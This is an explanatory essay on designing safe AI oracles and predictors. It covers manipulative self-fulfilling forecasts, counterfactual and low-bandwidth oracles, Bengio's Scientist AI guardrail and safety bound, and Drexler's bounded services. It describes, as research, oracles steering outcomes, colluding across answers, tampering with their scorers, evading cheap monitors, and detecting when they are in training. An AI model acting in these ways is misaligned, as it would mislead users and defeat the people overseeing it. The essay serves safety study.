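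Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network a little after each error, passed this test and went on predicting zero. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which trains many programs, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often failed. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, but a program that had happened to make its future questions easier did well when the programs were compared, so the method copied it.

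Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next one. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without a population. In those runs, the program had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the higher rewards from that earlier move were wrongly attributed to cooperating in the current round.

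Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefits from whatever it changed. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and comparisons were very frequent.

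It did not work in a simulated news service, where the articles shown to readers gradually changed both their interests and which of them kept using the service. Population-based training, which chooses between versions of a system according to how well they perform over time, made the service's predictions more accurate but also made its readers change faster. The simulation was small, and its designers had built in the ways readers could change. Still, the result matters for oracles because it shows that a developer can reintroduce the incentive without changing the score, just by choosing between versions in this way. Companies do something similar when they keep whichever version of a product has the best figures after a month.

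### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle breaks the connection between an answer's effects and its score. For each question there is a small chance of what they call an erasure, in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

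R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity being forecast, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)², and I_E is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. An answer is scored only when it can't influence anyone, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

Suppose the newspaper erases one forecast in a hundred, and that the bank has a 4% chance of failing when no forecast appears. The oracle's expected reward is then

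−0.01 × [(o − 0.04)² + 0.04 × 0.96]

The uncertainty in the right-hand term no longer depends on o, so the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by answering 4%. Announcing certain failure would now make that penalty 25 times as large. When the paper does publish the 4% forecast, the true chance of failure rises to about 4.15%, a negligible difference.

The difference can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. An unread prediction left a company's profit unchanged. A published prediction changed it to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but actual profits were still 30% higher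 than its published predictions. For the company on course to earn 6, the self-consistent prediction, the one that would come true when published, was 10.5.

Heitzig argues that this makes the counterfactual oracle answer the wrong question. Its answer describes what would happen if readers never learned it. Once they have read it, that description no longer applies if the outcome depends on what they believe. The companies' investors would have done better with a forecast that took their own reaction into account.

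The objection has less force when people want a forecast to help them change the outcome. A driver needs to know whether the car will hit something if nobody brakes, and the warning is useful even though braking then prevents the collision. In general, a counterfactual forecast is useful for deciding whether to intervene, but much less useful for predicting what will happen after everyone has reacted to it. The startup founder in Heitzig's paper needs the second kind of prediction, because her chance of success depends on how hard people work and how much they invest after reading the answer.

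The design also learns slowly. If the paper erases one forecast in a hundred, it gets one scored answer for every hundred questions, and may wait a year for it. Erasing more forecasts would speed up the learning but withhold more answers that people wanted.

People can ask only questions whose answers an automatic system can score without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after its answer has been erased unread. People therefore can't use this oracle to predict the effects of a reform that nobody will try unless the oracle recommends it.

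Users must also avoid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, however natural that seems. If the first oracle can anticipate this, its best answer is a prediction of what happens after people read the second oracle's reply. Each oracle may then be predicting the effects of the other's forecasts, which makes self-fulfilling answers possible again. Competing newspapers could face the same problem. One paper's erasures would do little good if depositors could read another oracle's forecast in a rival paper, unless the papers coordinated their erasures.

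The argument also depends on the oracle being unable to interfere with the system that scores it. Commenters in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how to build an automatic judge that was secure against a superintelligence. The mathematics shows that the oracle has no reason to influence readers if its reward is delivered correctly, but it doesn't show how to ensure correct delivery or whether a network trained on this reward will pursue only that reward.

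### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle takes the other route and removes dangerous answers from the options. Armstrong and O'Rourke give it a list L of permitted answers, each of which people have good reason to think can't lead to its release. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will rise most next week, the reward could be

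R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's final rank. Picking the best performer earns 1, and picking the worst earns 0.

A short list of possible answers rules out elaborate deception, but it gives no protection in the bank example. Suppose the oracle may answer only "fails" or "survives", that it earns a reward of 1 for being right, and that depositors treat these words as forecasts of a 100% and a 0% chance of failure. "Survives" would be right 96% of the time, but "fails" would always be right because it would start a panic. The oracle therefore answers "fails", and the bank goes under.

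The newspaper could remove the alarming options and allow only 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, none of which can cause the collapse. But with squared error, the oracle will choose 2% over 4% for the same reason that it preferred 2.1% earlier, even though 4% would be almost exactly right. An oracle limited to this list also could never adequately warn of a bank that really was about to fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and recommend asking only suitable questions. The best are those whose answers don't depend on whether people know them, such as questions in mathematics. Others are acceptable if they are "top answer preserving". To check this, one can add a blank answer to the list and find which answer would earn the highest expected reward if the oracle had given the blank. One can then find which answer earns the highest expected reward when people read and react to each one.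 If the two answers match, influence has not changed the oracle's choice.

The bank question fails this test. If the oracle stays silent, "survives" is the best answer, with an expected reward of 0.96. Once depositors can react, "fails" earns 1. If the panic had raised the chance of failure only to 60%, "survives" would have remained the best answer and the question would have passed. But the newspaper can't tell whether asking is safe unless it knows how depositors would react to an answer. It might have a good idea of the reaction when the question is about a familiar bank, but probably not when it is about a plan unlike anything people have tried before.

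The design can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't. To choose which of several research projects to fund, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge this subjectively, without writing down the standard in advance. That makes the oracle far more useful, but it also rewards answers that lead to a favourable judgement, whether or not the project deserved it.

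The reward must cover one answer at a time. An oracle rewarded for a whole series of answers could spread a dangerous message across answers that each look harmless. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose people consider a five-bit answer safe but need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles may do best by each supplying half of a message that leads to their release.

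### Giving a range instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that oracles influence people, since people consult them in order to be influenced. The danger, in his view, is that several self-consistent answers usually exist, so a capable system can pick the one that leads to the outcome it prefers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule that people fix in advance.

The obvious requirement is that the true chance, after publication, should lie somewhere in the published set. But this is too weak. The range from 0 to 100% always satisfies it and says nothing, while for the bank the single values 4.17% and 100% each satisfy it too, so the choice between them is still there. Heitzig therefore allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on part of it. Let f(C) be the chance of failure after the newspaper publishes the set C. He calls C strongly self-consistent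 if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some subset of C. These subsets include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore include the baseline, which is the chance of failure when the oracle doesn't answer.

Several sets may still pass, but one of them is contained in all the others. This follows from Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski's theorem about operations whose output never shrinks when their input grows. The oracle reports this smallest set, which can be found by starting with the baseline and repeatedly adding the reactions to every part of the set so far. If forecasts don't affect the event, the result is a single number, the ordinary forecast.

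Arbitrary sets can be awkward to read. If depositors react only to the highest number in a published set, the smallest suitable set for the bank consists of separate points at 4%, 4.15%, 4.166% and so on, approaching 4.17%. Heitzig therefore also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. He assumes that the chance of the event never falls or jumps suddenly as the forecast rises, and that publishing a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. The smallest suitable interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly replacing each forecast with the chance it would produce.

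For the bank, with a baseline of 4%, this gives an interval from 4% to about 4.17% (1/24). This is a good answer because the true chance after publication lies inside the interval, and publishing it wouldn't start a panic. But it leaves out information that could matter to a banking regulator, which is that a published forecast of 100% would also come true.

Heitzig's more even-handed variant must report an interval that includes the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the bank, that interval runs from 0.04 to 1. It shows that a collapse is possible, but it's nearly useless as a forecast, and a headline giving the bank's chance of failure as 4% to 100% might well cause a run. His assumptions allow almost any reaction to such a headline. He calls the choice between the variants a real modelling decision, and people now have to make it instead of the oracle.

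The narrower rule can also keep readers from discovering a better outcome. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, but the process starts from a baseline of 40% and drifts downwards. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered points above that, and leaves out the 80% and 90% forecasts. The even-handed version runs from 10% to 90%. Heitzig defends omitting the higher forecasts from the interval version by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them. The founder might disagree, since a confident forecast would have helped her raise the money.

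The hardest practical problem is estimating the reactions. The procedure requires estimates of what would happen if the newspaper published many different sets, but we can observe only what follows the one it prints. An error in those estimates could put the interval in the wrong place. Heitzig lists this among his open questions.

Heitzig suggests that a neural network should estimate the reactions while a separate, fixed procedure searches for the set to report. Developers would train the network only on the accuracy of its estimates, and it would receive no learning signal from the choice of set. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that developers should also avoid keeping whichever network has the best long-run record, since this could accidentally restore the incentive to manipulate. Heitzig's separation of estimation from search closely matches Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's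 design for a predictor with no preference among outcomes, which treats its own published answers as if someone else had set them.

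## A predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes: Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that AI systems acquire dangerous goals through training. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that current systems have "goals that we did not put in". In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced these goals to both stages of training. A network first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and it reproduces some of the same patterns. Reinforcement learning can then teach it flattery, because human raters often score flattery above an unwelcome truth. Bengio also expects self-preservation to appear as an instrumental subgoal, even when nobody rewards it.

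Bengio wants to train a system that never acquires goals. If he is right, most precautions for oracles start too late. Armstrong and his co-authors, for example, assumed a system that already maximises reward, and proposed isolating it or arranging rewards so that honest answers would get the most.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called this system Scientist AI. They divided agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do in the world). They argued that dangerous agency requires all three, so an extremely intelligent system could be safe if it had no goals and few affordances. They warned that agentic behaviour might still arise in subtle ways.

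In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a mathematical argument for its safety. "Disinterested" means that the system has no stake in what its predictions bring about. The argument covers only one component, the predictor, a network that takes a question and returns a probability.

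### From "X" to "somebody said X"

An ordinary language model trains on text as people wrote it. If thousands of web pages claim that a diet cures arthritis, the model learns that such claims are likely text. Bengio's pipeline rewrites the sources before training, a step he calls contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of programs that somebody ran can enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The pipeline records that the society wrote this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

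The same step is meant to keep human goals out of the predictor. If a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, a language model trained on the novel learns to continue that speech. The predictor would instead receive a record that the author wrote the speech, and would have to explain why an author might write it.

For every claim in a communication act, the system must also consider the hypothesis that the claim is true. Suppose a company announces that its new drug lowers blood pressure. Before the announcement, the predictor gives the drug a 30% chance of working. It estimates that the company would make this announcement 90% of the time if the drug worked and 50% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drug works is now

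(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If a clinical trial then produces measurements that are eight times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one, the chance that the drug works rises to 86%. Users can ask what the company will say or whether the drug works, and the two questions have separate answers.

This should work best in subjects with plenty of measurements. In history or politics, nearly all the evidence is things people said, so the predictor would see few direct examples of facts. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many separate claims, so a compact explanation of the data will rely on facts. They also expect paraphrases, translations and contradictions to determine what each hypothesis means. They call these ideas assumptions and suggest tests, such as comparing the predictor's answers to "is X true?" and "would people say X?" across many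 subjects.

They list requirements for the rewriting step but don't give a finished algorithm. The step will involve some hard decisions. For example, a temperature that a nurse typed into a spreadsheet could count as a measurement or as the nurse's claim about one. A system that treats too many claims as measurements will accept their errors as fact.

### A fixed target

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, written

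P_n = P_0(· | D_n)

The prior, P_0, assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world before the system sees any data, and gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. D_n is the set of n rewritten records, which the developers fix before training starts. Updating the prior on those records gives the posterior. Developers measure how far the predictor is from the posterior with an objective J, which is zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

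Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its best approximation of P_n, whatever the effects of the answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is badly chosen. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for a problem this large, but more computing power should bring the network closer to it. More data changes P_n itself.

A second trained network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question, such as the steps of a proof for a mathematical conjecture. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answer over several such sets of statements. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe this arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The Explainer can be inventive because the predictor assesses its suggestions. Users can read the statements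 alongside the final probability.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if no part of it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, after release. This condition covers the objective, the weight-update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network.

The rule excludes much of what AI companies now do after the first stage of training. Developers can't use reinforcement learning from human feedback, because approval is an effect that an answer has on its reader. They can't reward the predictor for completing tasks in the world or continuously update it on the results of its own published forecasts. They also can't release several versions and keep the one that made the smallest errors, for the reason Krueger and colleagues found in their tests of population-based training.

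Developers can still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. It can learn that a forecast about a bank would start a panic, as long as training never favours an answer because it starts or prevents one. If a panic happens, developers can include it in later training data like any other historical event.

LawZero cannot start with an existing language model because of a separate requirement that the predictor train only on rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues still think retraining such a model with their method would be a useful experiment.

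They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. A consequence-invariant training process must behave the same way if two possible futures are exchanged, provided that the futures share the same past and have equal prior probability. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and they would steer the number toward 10.

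The mirror image of this world, with up and down swapped, is equally likely under the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −5 must forecast 25% at +5. The steering rule forecasts 75% at both places, so it fails. But a rule that steers the number towards zero passes, because its mirror image is the same rule. The definition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering, and the number it excludes depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

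An imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors by chance, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process be invariant. They say this invariance is hard to check from behaviour alone, and they leave open exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the ban on rewarding consequences.

### The guardrail

A scaffold decides what to release. For the bank in the previous section, forecasts of 4.17% and 100% would each come true if published. The predictor predicts what would follow from publishing each, as if somebody else had fixed the published number. The scaffold then chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here is 4.17%.

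The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Its designers specify a harmful event H, which here could be the bank's failure. The guardrail calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system returns no prediction. With α set at 0.1, the 4.17% forecast passes because releasing it raises the chance of failure from 4% to 4.17%, an increase of about 0.043 in log-odds. Releasing the 100% forecast would raise the log-odds by far more than 0.1, so the system would withhold it.

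Answers that pass individually can still do harm together. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise a 1% risk to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, and leave the proof for a particular system to future work. Their analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would not be true of a correct flood warning.

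### The safety bound

Training involves chance. The network starts with random weights and sees the data in random order, so one procedure can produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has removed some, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering. They sort the possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with about the same value of J. Their theorem is

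P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Training always makes accurate networks enormously more common than they would be by chance, which is not alarming in itself. Networks are therefore grouped into bands of similar accuracy, so that C_bad measures only whether training favours dangerous networks over safe ones that are about equally accurate. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed that either.

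Suppose at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band. If training makes dangerous networks up to 20 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 50 million. If it makes them up to 200 million times as common, the limit rises to 1 in 5. Once this factor, C_bad, reaches a billion, the bound allows any probability.

A factor of 200 million is fewer than 28 doublings, which isn't much for a process that adjusts billions of weights over a vast body of data. The argument therefore works only if R_shell is far smaller than one in a billion, and Bengio and colleagues think it is. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. They suppose this would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent,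 the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. Training would have to double that fraction more than 66,000 times to make such a predictor likely.

But errors in a network are rarely independent. If a predictor had learned to treat growing dependence on a chatbot as a sign of recovery, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in a thousand had learned this, R_shell would be at least 1/1,000, and even a 20-fold increase would allow a 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous predictor.

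Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. They count a systematic misreading of this kind as dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would conflict with other evidence that the objective takes into account. They also admit that their estimate of how rare it is could be badly wrong if the harmful errors are ones that barely affect J. The safety argument depends heavily on whether a few common mistakes could produce the whole harmful pattern.

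### Which steps are proofs

Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their definitions, and use "claim" or "assumption" for the rest. They prove the bound, given a finite C_bad, and prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They also prove that if the trained predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, cases where the predictor is confident and the posterior isn't become vanishingly rare.

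They assume the convergence itself, and also that the predictor will understand questions as people mean them, that the laws behind future events already operated in the past, and that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to produce a harmful posterior. Only informal arguments are given for R_shell and C_bad being small. R_shell should be small because harmful patterns of error are intricate and therefore rare. The argument for C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards these patterns, so any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation with something the training algorithm does respond to.

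Nobody can compute either quantity directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about networks as accurate as a finished predictor. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They could also test whether gradients and other quantities visible to the training algorithm predict which networks are dangerous. If so, that would be evidence that C_bad is large.

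A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and a guardrail based on the posterior is safe by assumption. However, this result does not cover a predictor that its developers release before it gets close enough to the posterior.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. These include small values of R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured. The theorem is still progress because it replaces a question about hidden goals with one about two numbers, and researchers can now look for evidence about each.

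### An optimiser inside the predictor

A network trained only to predict might develop an internal process that pursues a goal, because it needs some of the same machinery to model people who plan and deceive. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound holds whatever causes the errors. To cause a harm that is hard to bring about, an internal optimiser would have to make the guardrail underestimate risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way, and predictors that do this are rare at every level of loss. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

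Coordination doesn't require memory, however. The same weights answer every question, so a fixed rule in them could produce matching errors without any communication. An internal optimiser would be a single cause that makes 10,000 errors occur together, so the risk depends on how often training produces one. Bengio's argument that goals come from imitation and reward is a reason to expect fewer internal optimisers in a Scientist AI than in current chatbots, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often they would arise.

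The posterior itself raises a similar worry, because the best explanation of some data might involve a hidden malicious agent, and a predictor that adopted it might start to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest posterior would predict the agent's harmful acts, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network may represent information that never appears in its answers, and its developers may have no way to extract it. A predictor could contain the information that a plan is dangerous and still assign the plan a low probability of harm.

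The rewriting step helps with part of this problem. It lets people ask whether a statement is true separately from what a human would say about it, and training gives the network practice at answering both questions. The Explainer also helps, because its statements feed into the final probability. Training penalises an explanation if the probabilities of its statements don't fit the conclusion, which should discourage explanations that have no bearing on the conclusion.

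Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anything the network can't put into words. If such knowledge affected safety judgements, they would again rely on the bound, arguing that a harmful pattern of omissions would be rare. Their replies to both objections therefore depend on the same unproved premise.

### Competing without reinforcement learning

Developers rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their models can do, including long reasoning and work with software tools. Critics doubt that a predictor trained without feedback from the world could match these models. If it couldn't, people might not use it, and it would then prevent few accidents even if it were safe.

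Bengio and colleagues reply that only the predictor has to be free of goals. A scaffold can search databases, run simulations and plan experiments under written rules, then pass the results to the predictor as extra information for the current question. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, developers should reward it for bringing the predictor's answer closer to the posterior. They also argue that their data format loses nothing a language model would have, because one can recover next-word prediction by asking the predictor how likely a text is to continue with each possible word.

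This shows that the format could express the same knowledge, but not that training would be equally efficient, and Bengio and colleagues say they haven't tested the claim in their paper. Introducing a podcast interview with Bengio, 80,000 Hours reported his view that agents built this way might even be more capable because they would reason better. The host added that not everyone is convinced.

LawZero states in its summary that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible within the design, since a predictor closer to the posterior should also be a better guardrail. But the claim doesn't address the critics' comparison between the predictor and systems trained in ways its designers have ruled out. If developers train the predictor itself on the results of its actions, the safety argument no longer applies.

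### Filters that run out of time

The guardrail is a filter, and some filters provably can't work. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on standard assumptions from cryptography that certain problems take too long to solve. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing time to open. A large model has enough time to open it, but a filter that uses much less computing time does not. They also described a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is intractable, and concluded that safety can't come from a filter outside the model.

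Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this result, but part of it doesn't apply to their design. The predictor checks its own answers, so the guardrail needn't be weaker than the system it checks. The result also concerns attackers who disguise their requests, and the safety bound excludes such attackers. It doesn't show that a predictor with no hostile users and no goals of its own would produce harmful answers that its guardrail misses.

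The result is a bigger problem for LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for agents built by other companies. Customers will want the guardrail to be much cheaper to run than the agent it watches, and that creates the gap in computing power that the proof relies on. The attacker might be a user, or the agent itself if it is trying to evade the monitor. The guardrail could block every message it can't read, but that would also block harmless messages that look the same.

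### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. An honest predictor would answer a poisoner's question about doses accurately unless its guardrail intervened, and the theorem doesn't cover users who craft questions to get around the guardrail. They also exclude isolated honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior won't reflect the danger, so even a perfect predictor will miss it.

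The largest exclusion is any agent built on top of the predictor. A scaffold could use the predictor to find which of a thousand actions would earn the most money, carry it out, and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent, as with Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in writing the goal in the scaffold, where auditors can read it, instead of leaving it hidden in the weights. They haven't shown that such a system is safe. LawZero lists agentic extensions among its current research.

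### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By the end of 2026, LawZero had funding and an argument for Scientist AI, but no published test of a working one. Its *Research* page describes one relevant experiment, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), on ordinary language models. They disturbed a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed one sentence in a text. They either set some activations to zero, as in the training technique dropout, or added random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which kind of disturbance they had used.

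The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had between 8 and 32 billion weights. All of them could easily detect and locate the disturbances, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to tell dropout from noise from labelled examples in the prompt. One model, Qwen3-32B, had some ability to name the type without examples, and was more accurate when the disturbance was stronger. Its accuracy fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests it already had some association between each disturbance and its correct name.

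Developers have used dropout during training, and they sometimes add noise when running a finished model. A model that can distinguish dropout from noise might therefore have a clue about whether it is in training, even if the text it reads contains none. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses this clue to behave differently, but it supports LawZero's reluctance to rely on behavioural tests alone. The same caution would apply to tests of a trained predictor.

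In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is to be a guardrail that estimates the risk of other systems' actions and blocks those above a threshold. Testing an early version could show how accurate its risk estimates are and how much it costs to run, but a good record on ordinary cases wouldn't show how common dangerous predictors are.

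## Many bounded services instead of one agent: Drexler's view

Bengio wants to keep goals out of one very capable predictor. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needed to put so much ability into one system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that people imagined advanced AI as a mind because minds were the only high-level intelligence they knew. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and parts of it reply directly to Bostrom's book.

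Drexler began with how people produce AI. Researchers pick a task, such as recognising faces or steering a car, and then design and train a system to perform it. He called the task a service when a system performs it for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service more tightly as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

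In Drexler's scheme, developing a new service is itself a task that AI systems can perform. When a client wants something that no existing service provides, the development services build one that does. The whole collection could then do anything an AGI could do, even if no single service were general. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, with "comprehensive" replacing the "general" in AGI.

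Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compared bounded services to physical machines. A human body can run, lift and fight because evolution had to fit all three abilities into one animal. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job far better than a body can.

### Development and function

Drexler pointed out that AI developers routinely separate learning from working, whereas people do both with the same brain, often at the same time. Developers train a network with a great deal of data and computing power, fix its weights, and release it. The released version uses what it learned in training but doesn't have to keep learning.

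Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, but it would still take in one text, return another, and finish. It would not need machinery for building AI systems or a plan for the future of the world. A separate service develops translators, and its task is also bounded because it only has to produce a better translator.

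This separation lets developers test a fixed version thoroughly before releasing it. They can also pool experience. For example, a company that makes self-driving cars can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one improved version, and send it to every car, so no car has to change its own software.

Drexler also disputed the idea that optimising a system for performance would tend to broaden its goals. Well-optimised components, he wrote, would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination", because developers who reward speed and efficiency on one task remove whatever doesn't help with it.

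This argument is most convincing for short tasks. A translation service gains nothing from a data centre it could acquire next year, because its task ends once the page is translated. But Shah noted that a bounded service could still pursue an instrumental subgoal if doing so helped it before the deadline. A service with six months to finish a job might benefit from acquiring extra computers in the first week. Shah also thought that Drexler hadn't answered the worry about systems that learn or plan while running. A network with fixed weights can still do this if it has an external memory.

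### How services improve without rewriting themselves

Drexler argued that AI would accelerate its own development. He reasoned that advances in AI would let people automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI would therefore speed up AI research, and might eventually take over all of it.

Suppose one service searches for better network designs, another writes training code and a third builds tests. The search service finds a design that learns from half as much data. Developers use it to train a new coding service, which then helps them build a better search service. Each system stays as its developers released it until a newer version replaces it. The technology improves recursively, though none of the systems modifies itself. Drexler asked "where is the self?" to make this point in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable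 World*.

Drexler concluded that AI research could produce self-modifying agents but did not need them. Putting all the research jobs inside one agent would only make them harder to build and inspect. Alexander's review understates how far the automation of AI research could go. It describes full automation as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice, whereas Drexler expected automation to become nearly complete and saw no obvious limit to its pace.

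Drexler thought that such speed could be safe because basic research doesn't act on the world directly. It produces algorithms and training methods, and people could monitor it without approving every step. They would guide the applications much more closely, since working out what clients want is part of making a useful product. But a flaw in a training method can affect every application that developers build with it, so the research stage needs more scrutiny than this division of oversight suggests.

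### A vaccine programme

Drexler discussed biomedical research, where people might be tempted to give one powerful agent a broad goal. He proposed dividing the work among many systems, much as laboratories, reviewers, doctors and regulators divide it now. Under this plan, a vaccine programme could use the following services.

| Service | What it receives | What its developers reward |
|---|---|---|
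| Proposer | Research on the disease and earlier vaccines | Varied candidates that do well in later tests |
| Predictor | One candidate and data from past experiments | Accurate forecasts of protection and side effects |
| Critic | A candidate, its forecast and the evidence for both | Finding real flaws without raising false alarms |
| Tester | An experiment that people have approved | Accurate measurements that others can repeat |

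A health agency chooses the disease and sets the budget. The proposer suggests 1,000 candidates, the predictor makes a forecast for each, and the critic looks for problems in the best 50. Scientists read the results and choose ten candidates to test in the laboratory. People then decide whether any of the ten should go into clinical trials, and regulators later decide whether to license it. Drexler regarded oversight of spending, animal experiments and clinical use as part of the task, and noted that the law usually requires it.

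None of the four services is rewarded for getting a vaccine approved, let alone for eliminating the disease. The critic doesn't need information about who owns the candidate, and the predictor doesn't need the agency's plans. If the proposer suggests something dangerous, the others have no incentive to defend it.

Even services this narrow need carefully chosen rewards. If the developers score the predictor only on candidates that the scientists choose to test, it could raise its average score by giving favorable forecasts to candidates whose results are easy to predict, so that the scientists test those. The oracle in the bank example similarly did better by making events more certain. The agency could reduce this incentive by also testing some candidates chosen at random and scoring the predictor only on those.

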